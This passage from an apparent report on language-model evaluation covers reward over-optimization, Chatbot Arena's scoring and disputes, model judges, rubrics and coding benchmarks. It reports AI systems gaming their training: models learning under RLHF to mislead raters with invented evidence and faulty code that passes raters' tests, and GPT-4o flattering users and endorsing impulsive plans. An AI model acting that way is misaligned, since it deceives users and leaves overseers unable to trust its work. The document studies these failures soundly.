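A model trained against such scores can gain reward without writing better summaries. This over-optimization explains the team's earlier result, in which heavy training made summaries worse while the reward model predicted improvement. The reward model was trained on a fairly narrow range of summaries, and the heavily trained model wrote summaries outside that range.

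More data and larger reward models help, but slowly. Doubling the number of comparisons raised the reward model's accuracy by about 1.1 percentage points, and doubling the model's size raised it by about 1.8. Stopping early or using a stronger penalty also helps, as long as people keep checking the results. Human raters exposed the problem here, but they can't be relied on to do so when training exploits a weakness they share with the reward model.

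### Errors that raters can't detect

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether models could become more convincing without becoming more correct. They trained one small model to answer questions about long passages and another to write programs. Both tasks have known correct answers, so the team could check raters' judgments against them.

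For the questions, 35 experienced readers saw the passage, two possible answers, and the model's choice with an argument for it. They had three minutes to decide which answer was right. For the programs, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes and could write and run their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts.

| Task and source of the training reward | Change in approval | Raters' error rate, before and after RLHF | Wrong answers approved, before and after RLHF |
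|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, votes from Chatbot Arena | +9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Questions, ratings of similar answers | +6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Programs, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three cases, while the share of correct answers barely changed. In the second case, raters were wrong 58.5% of the time, whereas guessing between the two answers would have been wrong half the time. Raters used their full three minutes on the questions both before and after RLHF, and they spent slightly longer on the programs written after RLHF, so spending less time doesn't explain the decline in their accuracy.

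The trained question-answering model invented more plausible evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. The programming model's code was harder to read, so raters had to rely on their own tests, and the model wrote faulty programs that passed all of them.

The programming result partly reflects the study's design. There were too few human ratings of programs, so the team rewarded programs for passing the two simplest tests, because people usually wrote only two or three simple tests themselves. This reward agreed with raters almost as well as raters agreed with each other, but it was deliberately designed to imitate weak checking. The first question-answering case is closer to ordinary practice, since its reward came from votes that developers use. All of the models had about 7 billion parameters and were weak by today's standards, so the size of the effect may be different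 in current models.

For these tasks, bonuses, a few minutes and a way to run code weren't enough for raters to judge answers reliably. Much more time can be enough, since groups of three to five people with no time limit produced the correct answers to the reading questions. But judging every comparison that way would be very expensive. When Wen and colleagues instead trained models on the correct answers, accuracy improved and the models misled raters far less often, but this is possible only where someone already knows the right answer.

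### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The new version flattered users and endorsed their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI finished releasing it on April 25 and had noticed the problem by April 27. It changed the model's system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version the next day.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that, before the release, results from the company's standard tests of behavior, mathematics, coding and chat generally looked good. A trial with a small number of users also suggested that people liked the new model. Such trials record thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between answers shown side by side, and how much people use the model.

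The main warning came from expert testers who spent time talking to the model. Some said it "felt" slightly off, though they were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time but had no test for it in its release process. It put users' positive response ahead of the testers' doubts, and later called this the wrong decision.

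The update also added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a new training reward. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had each looked beneficial separately, but together weakened the main reward that had kept sycophancy in check. In its first public explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company wrote that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Neither account includes data that would let outsiders measure how much each change contributed.

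This case resembles the 55% example more than Stiennon and colleagues' over-optimized summaries. People in the trial approved of the model, so more of the same ratings would probably have made OpenAI more confident in releasing it. A thumbs-up records whether someone liked an answer at the time, but flattery can cause harm later, for instance when a user acts on an impulsive plan.

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process, give more weight to expert testers, and block a release over bad behavior even when user trials look good. A dedicated test is the most direct remedy, but someone has to suspect a problem before they can write a test for it. Acting on testers' doubts can also catch problems that nobody has named yet, but it requires the company to overrule favorable trial results based on a few people's impressions.

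## How far can a public preference leaderboard be trusted?

A public preference leaderboard is good evidence that its voters prefer the higher-scoring of two models when the scores are far apart. It is much weaker evidence about models ranked next to each other, and a model can gain points through style as well as substance. The best-documented example is Chatbot Arena, a website that began in 2023 as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley. Its operators later renamed it LMArena and then Arena.

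### From votes to scores

Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Chatbot Arena*, describe the procedure:

1. A visitor types any prompt, and two models answer it without their names being shown.
2. The visitor compares the answers and can continue the conversation if the first ones don't settle the matter.
3. The visitor votes for one answer, calls a tie, or marks both as bad.
4. The site then reveals the models' names.

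The team chose comparisons because thousands of strangers would probably not grade on the same scale. It also removed conversations that named a model or company.

A plain win rate would be unfair, since some models face stronger opponents than others. Arena instead uses the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each language model a strength $\xi$ and assumes that

$$P(\text{A beats B}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\xi_A - \xi_B)}}$$

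This is the same formula that turns reward scores into probabilities. A program finds the model strengths that make the recorded votes most probable. It can then rank two models that were never compared directly, as long as comparisons with other models connect them. The method assumes that one number can describe each model's strength, so the score of a model that is excellent at code and poor at poetry depends on how often visitors ask for each.

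The site reports these strengths on the same 400-point scale as Elo scores, so a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of votes, and a 20-point lead means about 53%. With $n$ direct votes between two models, the 95% margin of error near an even split is $0.98/\sqrt{n}$. A 20-point lead is 2.9 percentage points above an even split, and the margin shrinks to that size at about 1,200 votes. With that many votes, a significance test would still miss a real 20-point lead about half the time. Detecting it 80% of the time would take about 2,400 votes.

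Neighboring models on a public leaderboard often have nearly equal scores. A third-party tracker, LLM Reference's *Chatbot Arena*, lists 200 models with scores from 953 to 1528, and its top entry is a version of Gemini 4 on the text leaderboard of October 28, 2026. The top model should beat the bottom one about 96% of the time. But the average gap between neighbors is only 2.9 points, or a win rate of 50.4%, and it would take about 55,000 direct votes between two such models to reduce the margin of error to the size of that lead. Votes against other opponents also help, but many differences between adjacent ranks on a list this long can't mean much. Jha's estimates of how a change of raters reorders long rankings also suggest this.

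### What an open website does well

Arena's prompts come from people who wanted an answer or wanted to see what the models would do. By January 2024, about 90,000 users had cast 240,000 votes in more than 100 languages. New prompts arrive every day, so a developer can't simply train on the test questions, as can happen with a fixed benchmark. But some prompts recur constantly, and LMArena's *Leaderboard Changelog* reports that limiting the most common ones removed about 10% of votes.

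Arena's voters write their own prompts, so nobody has to guess what the user meant. This solves one of the main problems with the InstructGPT evaluation, but it may also help explain the preference for agreement that Bhattacharjee and colleagues found in Arena's votes. Voters who ask factual questions also often don't know the answers.

Chiang and colleagues found that the crowd's votes agreed well with those of expert raters. Newer evidence suggests that the comparisons are also stable over time. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) examined about 1.26 million votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of models that hadn't changed. In 14 pairs that visitors judged often in both years, the share of "both are bad" votes rose from 15.5% to 23.3%. Among the 2024 votes that picked a winner, however, the stronger model's share showed no trend.

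Voters seem to have become harder to please. Chen and colleagues tracked individual voters by an identifier based on their network address and found that the same voters grew harsher by about 1.9 percentage points a month. Newcomers in 2024 were also harsher on their first recorded vote than newcomers in 2023. The trend remained after the researchers controlled for the language, content and difficulty of prompts. They think that better models elsewhere raised people's expectations.

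This is a good argument for asking which answer is better instead of whether an answer is good enough. But a stable preference can still be mistaken. If visitors consistently overlook a kind of error, more votes will make the ranking more precise without correcting for that error.

### Length, formatting and tone

In 2024, people wondered why GPT-4o-mini, a small model, ranked so high and Claude models so low. The group then running the site, LMSYS, suspected that presentation was part of the reason. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) describes how it added four measures of style to the Bradley–Terry model: length in tokens and the numbers of headers, lists and bold passages. For each measure $f$, it used the relative difference between the answers,

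$$\frac{f_A - f_B}{f_A + f_B}$$

and then put the results on a common scale. Answers of 500 and 520 tokens differ by 0.02 before that last step, and answers of 20 and 40 tokens by 0.33, although the gap is 20 tokens in both cases.

The rest of the calculation works like Stiennon and colleagues' adjustment for summary length. Length had by far the largest coefficient, 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold text. Some models moved a long way:

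| Model | Rank before adjustment | Rank after adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o-latest | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 10 |

The text leaderboard now shows the style-adjusted ranking by default. The adjustment doesn't fully separate substance from style, because it relies on ordinary votes rather than an experiment that varies style alone. LMSYS acknowledges that a longer answer may win because it explains its reasoning, in which case the adjustment removes some real quality. The effects of style also vary by task. In August 2025, the operators noticed that style affected votes differently when models answered with web search, and they returned the search leaderboard to unadjusted scores while they investigated.

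An adjustment also covers only the features somebody thought to measure. In a later analysis, Arena counted emojis and had a Gemini model classify the tone of each answer. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78%. Very negative answers also narrowly beat neutral ones, probably because some visitors had asked to be made fun of. After adjustment for tone, emojis and formatting, Grok 3 and an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick fell in the ranking, while Claude 3.7 rose. We can't tell from votes alone how much of the cheerful models' advantage came from their tone, since cheerful answers may have been better in other ways.

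### The Llama 4 dispute

That experimental version of Maverick had already caused a dispute in April 2025. The blogger Willison (2025) reproduces statements from both sides. In its launch announcement, which Willison also quotes, Meta credited "an experimental chat version" of Maverick with a score of 1417 on LMArena. Meta released a different version for download.

LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that the tested model was customized to appeal to human preferences. LMArena published more than 2,000 of the model's head-to-head comparisons, and The Decoder (2025) found that the model's answers were consistently longer and more heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons. Meta said it had optimized the tested version for "conversationality", according to AiNews. The public version scored below older models such as Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet when LMArena tested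 it.

The votes apparently reflected what visitors liked about the experimental version, but readers could easily take its score as evidence about a model that behaved differently. The episode also suggests how much a developer can gain by tuning a model for this kind of vote, though the two versions may have differed in more than tone and formatting.

LMArena promised to change its policies. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* now requires a developer that wants a score listed before a model's full public release to confirm in writing that the tested and released versions are identical. Arena removes the model from the leaderboard if they differ.

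### Private tests and selective publication

Later that month, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, criticized how large developers used the site. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, whose models compete there. The team found that Meta had tested 27 private variants on the main leaderboard in the run-up to Llama 4, and that Google had tested 10 between January and March 2025. Developers didn't have to publish the scores of variants they chose not to release.

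Publishing only the best of several scores inflates the result even if the variants are identical. A score from 1,000 votes against evenly matched opponents has a standard error of about 11 points. The best of 10 such scores will, on average, be 1.54 standard errors above the truth, or about 17 points. The expected inflation for other cases is:

| Identical variants tested | 1,000 votes each | 3,000 votes each |
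|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points | 0 points |
| 2 | 6 points | 4 points |
| 10 | 17 points | 10 points |
| 27 | 22 points | 13 points |
| 50 | 25 points | 14 points |

Singh and colleagues reported much larger gains from a simulation, but their figures conflict. The summary gives about 100 points for 10 variants, while the main text gives about 50 points for 20. LMArena objected in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the size of the gain depended on how much variation the researchers chose to put into the simulation. It estimated the real effect at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, close to the 14 points in the table.

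The researchers also tried the strategy on LMArena. They submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model, which scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models in between. LMArena replied that the confidence intervals overlapped, so the gap was noise. That is correct, since two identical models would differ by at least that much about a quarter of the time. But a developer who can pick the higher of two noisy scores can still gain four places without improving the model.

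The operators' main defense was that the inflation disappears as new votes arrive after release. This is correct for identical variants. If the winner of 10 tests starts with 1,000 private votes and then collects 2,000 new ones, the expected inflation in the combined score falls from 17 points to about 6. Leaving the private votes out of the public score would remove the inflation immediately.

Real variants, however, differ in how much they appeal to visitors. Suppose the true appeal of 10 variants has a standard deviation of 15 points. The best observed score will then be about 29 points above the group's average. About 10 of those points are luck and will disappear with new votes, while the other 19 will remain because visitors really do prefer that variant.

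The two sides disagree mainly about those remaining points. LMArena considers them a benefit because it thinks a benchmark should help developers find their best model. Singh and colleagues worry that developers are fitting their models to Arena's visitors instead of improving them generally. If the chosen variant follows instructions better, users elsewhere will benefit too, but if it mostly adds emojis, the gain may not be worth much outside the site.

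Large developers also receive more of Arena's data, which could help them fit their models to it. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google's models had received 19.2% of the data and OpenAI's 20.4%, compared with 29.7% for 83 open-weight models together. LMArena replied that open models accounted for 40.9%, and that a much lower figure attributed to the researchers left out models such as Llama and Gemma. The disagreement is partly about definitions, because the researchers counted fully open-source models separately, at 8.9%. Adding these to the open-weight models gives 38.6%.

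To test whether the data helps, the researchers fine-tuned a model on mixtures containing different shares of it. Raising the share from zero to 70% increased the model's win rate on the ArenaHard benchmark from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited benefits on other tasks. LMArena objected that ArenaHard has 500 fixed questions and uses a language model as the judge, so the result doesn't show a gain in human votes. That's a fair objection to the size of the effect, but the contrast with other tasks is still some evidence that developers can improve on Arena-style prompts without improving as much elsewhere.

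Arena has since adopted some of the researchers' recommendations, but not the most important one:

| Recommendation from Singh and colleagues | Arena's rules in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Publish every score, including those of private variants | Arena gives private results only to the developer, who can withdraw a variant |
| Set a public limit on private variants, such as three at a time | Developers can test several, as far as capacity allows |
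| Remove equal shares of proprietary and open models | The rules set no such quota |
| Show models to visitors fairly | Public models usually have equal chances, with some exceptions, and Arena reweights the votes |
| Disclose which models have been removed | Arena keeps a public list |

Arena also marks a privately tested model's score as preliminary until the model receives enough new votes after release. In its reply to the researchers, LMArena had proposed a threshold of 2,000 new votes for developers that tested more than 10 models in parallel, but the current rules don't give a number. Readers still can't tell how many unpublished attempts came before a published score.

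### Two votes that changed first place

A few votes can decide first place on a leaderboard, even when it has tens of thousands of them. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences*, searched older Arena data for the votes whose removal would most affect the ranking. Removing two of the 57,477 votes replaced one version of GPT-4 with another at the top.

Both votes recorded losses by the second-placed version to much weaker models, ranked 43rd and 45th. Surprising results like these have a large effect because the Bradley–Terry method sets each model's strength so that its expected number of wins matches its actual number. If a model lost a comparison it had a 97% chance of winning, deleting that vote removes 0.97 expected wins and no actual ones, so the model's strength has to rise to make up the difference. Deleting a loss to an equal opponent removes only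 0.5 expected wins.

The result is less serious than it sounds, because the researchers looked for the most damaging votes, and removing two at random would almost never matter. The top two models were also both versions of GPT-4, with nearly equal scores. Removing 17 of 109,892 games similarly changed the top team in a ranking of professional basketball teams. The test is best understood as a way to find rankings that are too close to call.

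MT-Bench was much more robust, since changing its top-ranked model required removing 92 of 3,355 human votes. Huang and colleagues attribute this to its expert raters and carefully designed questions. It also compared only six models, so the leader may have been further ahead. Deliberate vote manipulation is a separate risk, and since September 2025 the leaderboard's operators have filtered out users with statistically anomalous voting patterns.

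Arena now gives each model a range of possible ranks as well as a single place, which is a sensible response to close results. As Arena explains, the range depends on whether the models' confidence intervals overlap. Take three models with these scores:

| Model | Score and 95% interval | Place | Range of ranks |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1500 ± 6 | 1 | 1–2 |
| B | 1490 ± 5 | 2 | 1–2 |
| C | 1478 ± 5 | 3 | 3 |

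A and B count as tied because their intervals overlap, with A's starting at 1494 and B's ending at 1495. This rule is cautious. If the errors in the two scores are independent, the margin of error for the difference is about 8 points, so A's 10-point lead would pass a direct test. For most readers, though, missing a real difference is a smaller problem than treating every difference in rank as real. The intervals cover only random error in the votes, not the effects of style or of choosing among private variants.

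### Arena in late 2026

Arena is now a large business. In mid-2026, it reported more than 10 million monthly users and more than 82 million votes in total. *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026) reports that every major AI lab uses the leaderboard and that annualized revenue from paid evaluations had reached $100 million. Investors valued the company at $3.1 billion in October, according to *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026).

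Arena earns money by selling evaluations to businesses and AI labs, including labs whose models it ranks. This gives it a reason to keep large developers happy, but also to protect the ranking's reputation, because developers would have little use for a score that nobody believed. Arena publishes its ranking code and part of its data, so outsiders can check some of the work, but not the private results.

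Developers still submit their newest models. Arena added Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra to its text leaderboard in November 2026, according to Releasebot's *Arena AI Release Notes*. The company has also expanded into images, video, web search and coding. In June it launched an agent leaderboard that relies on signals from people's sessions, such as file downloads and retries, rather than preference votes alone.

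Arena has also changed how it collects votes. Since March 2026, it has turned 10% of ordinary one-model chats into comparisons between two randomly chosen models, and in May it began counting votes from these comparisons. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* reports that these chats contain longer and harder prompts, with more coding. The votes may reflect everyday use better than votes from people who came to compare models. But they also showed two new biases, toward the answer on the left and toward models from the same company as the earlier replies in the chat. Arena added a correction for each to the Bradley–Terry calculation. Scores from before and after the change reflect somewhat different prompts and voters, so small changes in scores over time are hard to interpret.

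### Leaderboards with recruited raters

Other leaderboards choose their voters more carefully. HUMAINE, the Prolific project behind Petrova and colleagues' study, recruits participants and weights their votes to match census data, while Arena's visitors decide whether to take part. HUMAINE's conversations are also longer, with at least three turns, compared with an average of 1.3 in Arena's early data.

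Petrova and colleagues knew their participants' ages, so they could show that younger and older people ranked the models differently. An open website can't make that comparison unless it also collects ages. If its visitors are mostly young, its rankings will largely reflect young people's preferences, however many votes it collects.

Scale AI's SEAL Showdown draws on the company's own network of contributors and, like Arena, adjusts for style. The company's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) also covers who the users are, what they ask about, and how models compare with and without extended reasoning. Knowing who the raters are makes it easier to judge whether a ranking applies to a particular group of users. But these contributors aren't a random sample of the public either, and Scale AI has its own commercial interests because it also sells data to AI developers.

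Some newer leaderboards cover only one kind of task. Copilot Arena compares code suggestions inside programmers' editors, and SciArena compares answers to scientific questions. *DSArena* (2026) has people compare complete data analyses, records the reasons for their votes, and also checks how the analysis ran. A company choosing a model for data analysis would probably learn more from these votes than from a general score that includes votes on jokes and poems.

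Recruiting people costs money, so projects that recruit their voters usually have far fewer votes than Arena. Even HUMAINE's large panel could not separate many of the lower-ranked models. A representative panel can correct for an unrepresentative sample of voters, but it needs as many votes as an open website to separate two models that people like almost equally.

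## Can model judges, rubrics or checkable tasks replace human raters?

Computers can do much of the grading that raters used to do, but people still have to decide what counts as a good answer. Automatic grading works best for code and other tasks whose results a program can test. Human preference is still the most direct measure for conversation and writing.

### How a model judge works

A model judge is a language model that compares or scores answers from other models. For a comparison, its prompt contains the user's request, two answers labelled A and B, and an instruction such as "choose the more helpful and accurate answer, and reply with A, B or tie". A program then calculates a win rate from the verdicts, as it would from human votes.

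Model judges are attractive mainly because they cost less than human raters. Jha had three open-weight judges make 5,000 judgments each, and a single workstation finished each set in 49 to 122 minutes. Model judges still depend on human judgment, though less visibly. Someone writes the criteria in the prompt, most judge models have learned from human preferences in training, and researchers usually test a judge by comparing its verdicts with people's.

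The order of the answers can change a model judge's result. Suppose a judge compares models X and Y on 100 prompts. It picks X's answer on 45 and Y's on 35, whatever the order, and on the other 20 it picks whichever answer comes first. X's win rate is 65% if its answers always come first and 45% if they always come second.

The usual remedy is to run every comparison twice with the order swapped. If the verdict flips, *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends calling a tie or sending the case to a person. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) counts a win only when the judge picks the same answer in both orders. In the example, X would have 45 wins, 35 losses and 20 ties, or 55% with each tie counted as half a win. Swapping doubles the number of judgments, and it can't show whether those 20 pairs were equal or the judge failed to tell them apart.

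### What agreement with people means

Model judges became popular in 2023 with MT-Bench, whose test conversations come with human verdicts. Strong judges from that period agreed with people more than 80% of the time on general chat, according to *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026). *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 later models as judges in March and April 2026. The models matched the human verdict in 79% to 85% of 2,391 MT-Bench comparisons.

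Cohen's kappa for the same judges was much lower, between 0.38 and 0.51. Norman and colleagues attribute the gap to chance agreement, but chance can't explain most of it. If A, B and tie were equally common verdicts, 85% agreement would give a kappa of about 0.78. More likely, the percentages leave out comparisons that people called ties, while kappa seems to include them. A kappa of 0.48 would then mean agreement on about 65% of all comparisons. The judges probably agreed with people often when people had a preference, but much less often when they called a tie.

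A judge's agreement rate with human raters also has to be compared with how often people agree with each other. If each rater picks the better answer 84% of the time, as in the earlier example, a judge that was always right would agree with a single rater only 84% of the time. A judge that agreed 80% of the time would be right about 94% of the time if its mistakes were unrelated to the rater's. If people instead disagree because their tastes differ, no judge that gives everyone the same verdict can agree with them more than 84% of the time.

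A model judge can also agree with human raters because it makes the same mistakes. The crowd workers in Hosking and colleagues' study missed many factual errors in assertive answers, so a judge that caught those errors would have agreed with them less often than a judge that missed the errors too.

Norman and colleagues therefore also used JudgeBench, whose 350 items have labels for objective correctness. The judges differed far more on it than on MT-Bench:

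| Judge | Agreement on MT-Bench | Agreement on JudgeBench | Position bias on MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.9% | 96.4% | 3.8 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 84.8% | 95.6% | 0.4 points |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84.1% | 66.4% | 5.7 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 83.6% | 81.2% | 8.3 points |
| Qwen 3 8B | 81.0% | 64.5% | 19.2 points |

Position bias here is how far a judge is from picking the first and second answers equally often when it sees every pair in both orders. Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 3.1 Pro look almost equally good on MT-Bench, but Llama is a poor choice for grading answers that can be wrong. The researchers turned off reasoning in models that have it, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, so these models might do better in normal use.

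### Biases that more judgments don't remove

A model judge can be very consistent and still biased. When Norman and colleagues repeated the test, Qwen 3 8B's verdicts were almost perfectly stable (0.992, where 1 is perfect), although it had the worst position bias of the 21 judges. Repeating a comparison with the answers in the same order therefore doesn't remove the bias.

*MEDit-Bench* (2026) found the same combination in video editing. Repeated runs of Gemini 3 Pro agreed with each other 83% to 87% of the time, but the model tended to favor whichever video came first. When the human verdicts were unanimous and the judge's three runs all agreed, the judge matched people only 66.1% of the time. The human-made video always came first in that comparison, so position bias may have lowered the figure.

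A judge's sensitivity to the order of the responses also depends on the task. For the 16 judges that Norman and colleagues tested in both orders, the median share of verdicts that flipped was 9% on MT-Bench and 17% on JudgeBench. Jha's three judges reversed their preference on 24% to 45% of items. When Jha changed only the format in which one judge reported its verdict, the verdict stayed the same 47% of the time.

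Answer length seems to be less of a problem for model judges than it was. Norman and colleagues found that the correlation between the difference in length and the verdict was below 0.011 for all 21 judges, but they used a single prompt and warn against generalizing.

Model judges also tend to recognize and favor their own text. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* cites later work that links this preference to how familiar the text is, not only to which model family wrote it. The problem is smaller when the same model wrote both answers. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* used GPT-5.1 to judge two ways of running GPT-5.1, so self-preference shouldn't have helped either side. It also used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to check a sample of 50 queries.

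Combining several judges can reduce such biases. Subasic and colleagues found single judges unreliable on UPHELD's conversations, and a combination trained on the human ratings improved the correlation with people's ratings by about 30%.

Another way is to correct one judge's confidence. *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) treats favoritism as overconfidence about a group of answers. Suppose a judge gives answers from its own model family an 80% chance of winning, but people choose them only 65% of the time. The correction lowers the judge's estimates for that group, which can reverse close verdicts. *DIAL* (2026) first estimates the effect of order, then uses a limited number of human comparisons to bring several judges closer to people's preferences. These methods need fewer human ratings than a full evaluation, but they still need some, and they pass on any bias in those ratings.

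### Instructions that a program can check

A short program can replace the judge for some requests. IFEval, a benchmark from 2023, tests whether models follow instructions that such a program can verify. Suppose a user asks for an apartment advertisement that has at most 60 words, mentions the balcony at least twice and doesn't use the word "cozy". The program counts the words, counts the mentions of "balcony" and searches for "cozy". It costs almost nothing to run and always gives the same result for the same answer, and answers don't score higher for being long or flattering.

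The developer can report the share of instructions followed or the share of prompts on which the model followed every instruction. If each prompt contains three instructions and the model follows each one 90% of the time, independently of the others, it will follow all three on 73% of prompts.

These tests don't measure whether the answer is good. The two-word answer "Balcony balcony" passes all three checks, while an excellent advertisement of 61 words fails, though few users would mind its length. Someone also had to choose the instructions and decide whether "third-floor" is one word or two. The chosen instructions favor things that are easy to count, so the tests leave out requests to be tactful or to explain something to a beginner.

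Mathematics problems with known answers and programs that must pass tests can be checked in the same way. For these tasks, the correct result is a much larger part of what the user wants, so passing is better evidence that the answer is useful.

### Rubrics written for one prompt

A rubric is a list of criteria that an expert writes for a particular prompt, usually with points attached. A model then reads an answer and marks which criteria the answer meets. This suits questions where a good answer can be worded in different ways but must include or avoid certain things.

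Suppose a parent writes that a two-month-old baby has a fever of 38.5 °C. A doctor might write this rubric:

| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Tells the parent to get medical care immediately | 10 |
| Explains that fever is more dangerous at this age | 4 |
| Suggests giving aspirin | −8 |

A warm, well-organized answer that explains the danger but suggests aspirin and waiting until morning would score −4 out of 14. A blunt "Take her to a hospital now" would score 10, or 71%. A rater without medical training might well prefer the first answer.

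A rubric has an advantage over an ordinary preference rating because the expert supplies the medical knowledge in advance, so the grader only has to recognize whether the answer contains it. But the grader will miss a dangerous mistake that the expert did not anticipate, and the points are the expert's opinion. Scoring separate criteria can also lose information that an expert's overall choice contains, as happened with the lawyers in JudgmentBench.

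HealthBench Professional, a medical benchmark, is a current example of rubric grading. OpenAI's September 2026 launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports scores of 63.4% for that model and 60.5% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI adjusted the scores for length and says it used GPT-5.4 to grade the Claude models in the comparison. A rubric therefore doesn't avoid model judges, but it narrows what they have to judge. Deciding whether an answer mentions urgent care is easier than deciding which of two answers is better.

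### Would a maintainer merge the change?

For code, a developer can combine tests and rubrics. Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing FrontierCode*, argue that earlier coding benchmarks measured only whether a change worked. They cite METR experiments in which changes that passed a benchmark's tests often weren't good enough for the maintainers who decide what goes into a project's code.

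More than 20 maintainers of open-source projects built FrontierCode's tasks, spending over 40 hours on each. The prompts are short and leave the model to work out much of what the maintainer wants. Grading combines tests that run the code with rubrics for qualities such as style and whether the change stays within scope. Some criteria are blockers, meaning that a maintainer would reject a change that failed them. A solution that fails any blocker scores zero.

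Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (October 2026) has 43% more blocking criteria and puts more emphasis on thoroughness. In one kind of task, the prompt reports a bug that also exists in a related part of the code. A model that fixes only the reported instance has followed the prompt literally, but a maintainer would want both fixed.

Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest score at launch, 45.5%, ahead of GPT-6 Astra at 42.8% and Grok 4.7 at 28.6%. A solution that clears every blocker can still lose points on other criteria, so these scores are not the share of changes that maintainers would merge.

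Maintainers also don't review each model's work. They wrote down their standards beforehand, and the benchmark predicts what they would decide. The standards may be stricter than real practice, since in 80% of the tasks the reference solution differs from the original project's change, often because audits had found subtle flaws.

Cognition sells coding models, so it has an interest in the result. Its SWE-2 ranked third of eight models on the previous version of the benchmark, with 50.0%, but sixth on version 2.0, with 23.9%. This drop makes it unlikely that the company designed version 2.0 to favor its model. SWE-2's training may have suited the earlier version unusually well.

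Small choices by developers can still affect the results. When OpenAI tested Astra on the previous version of the benchmark, it added a message telling the model to reuse existing utilities, follow established conventions and aim for "clean, mergeable code". This makes the test easier, because the benchmark is meant to measure whether a model can infer such preferences, and the message states some of them. OpenAI says it did not optimize the message for the test and that the message resembles one in its coding product.

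### Professionals comparing finished work

OpenAI's GDPval, introduced in September 2025, still uses human preference ratings, but with different raters and tasks. Its 1,320 tasks come from 44 occupations in nine sectors of the American economy and take a professional seven hours on average. Experienced workers in those occupations based the tasks on their own work, such as legal briefs, slide decks and sales forecasts.

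Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work* describes a blind comparison in which graders from the relevant profession see a model's output and a human professional's for each task. They rate one as better than, as good as or worse than the other. Graders may still recognize the model's output by its usual formatting.

Axios' *Bots are elbowing out humans in skill at office work* (2025) reported that in the first results, from 220 tasks, graders rated Claude Opus 4.1's work as good as or better than the professional's 47.6% of the time. Fortune (2025) reported that GPT-5.2 had reached 70.9% by December 2025. The best model in a later update reached roughly 74%.

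These figures count every tie in the model's favor, so equal quality would score above 50%. For example, if two equally good professionals tied on 20% of tasks, each would match or beat the other 60% of the time. If each tie counted as half a win, GPT-5.2's win rate could be anywhere from 35% to 71%, depending on the number of ties. The rise from 47.6% to 70.9% is still far larger than chance would produce on 220 tasks.

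GDPval's graders can notice professional errors that crowd workers would miss, and they judge something close to what an employer would receive. Their ratings still depend partly on taste, and a polished document with a hidden mistake may impress them too. OpenAI also offers an automated grader, so a score on these tasks may not come from people. The evaluation company Artificial Analysis scores its adaptation, GDPval-AA v2, in Elo points instead of as a percentage from comparisons with professionals' work, so its results aren't comparable with OpenAI's.

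### What developers report in 2026

Launch documents from late 2026 lead with tasks that have checkable results. OpenAI's post for GPT-6 Astra opens with scores on FrontierMath, on the puzzle games of ARC-AGI-3 and on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity test. Its results tables cover areas such as computer use, professional work, coding, science and long documents, but include no win rate from human raters and no category for conversation or writing. People's opinions appear mainly in customer quotations.

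Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 begins with progress in coding, knowledge work and problem-solving. Vellum, an AI software company, reproduces part of the models' launch table, which includes GDPval-AA v2 and Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of command-line work. In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) likewise emphasized coding, cybersecurity and science, and mentioned only briefly that testers found the new models' communication clearer. Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) relies on FrontierCode, Terminal-Bench and a third coding benchmark.

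Launch posts are partly advertising, and a developer may collect preference ratings without publishing them. Microsoft AI's June 2026 technical report, *MAI-Thinking-1*, shows more of the process. The team chose its base model's design partly by negative log-likelihood on held-out text, which is log-perplexity. It then compared the finished assistant with competing models on public benchmarks and in side-by-side human evaluations, but the report's summary gives only the coding and mathematics scores.

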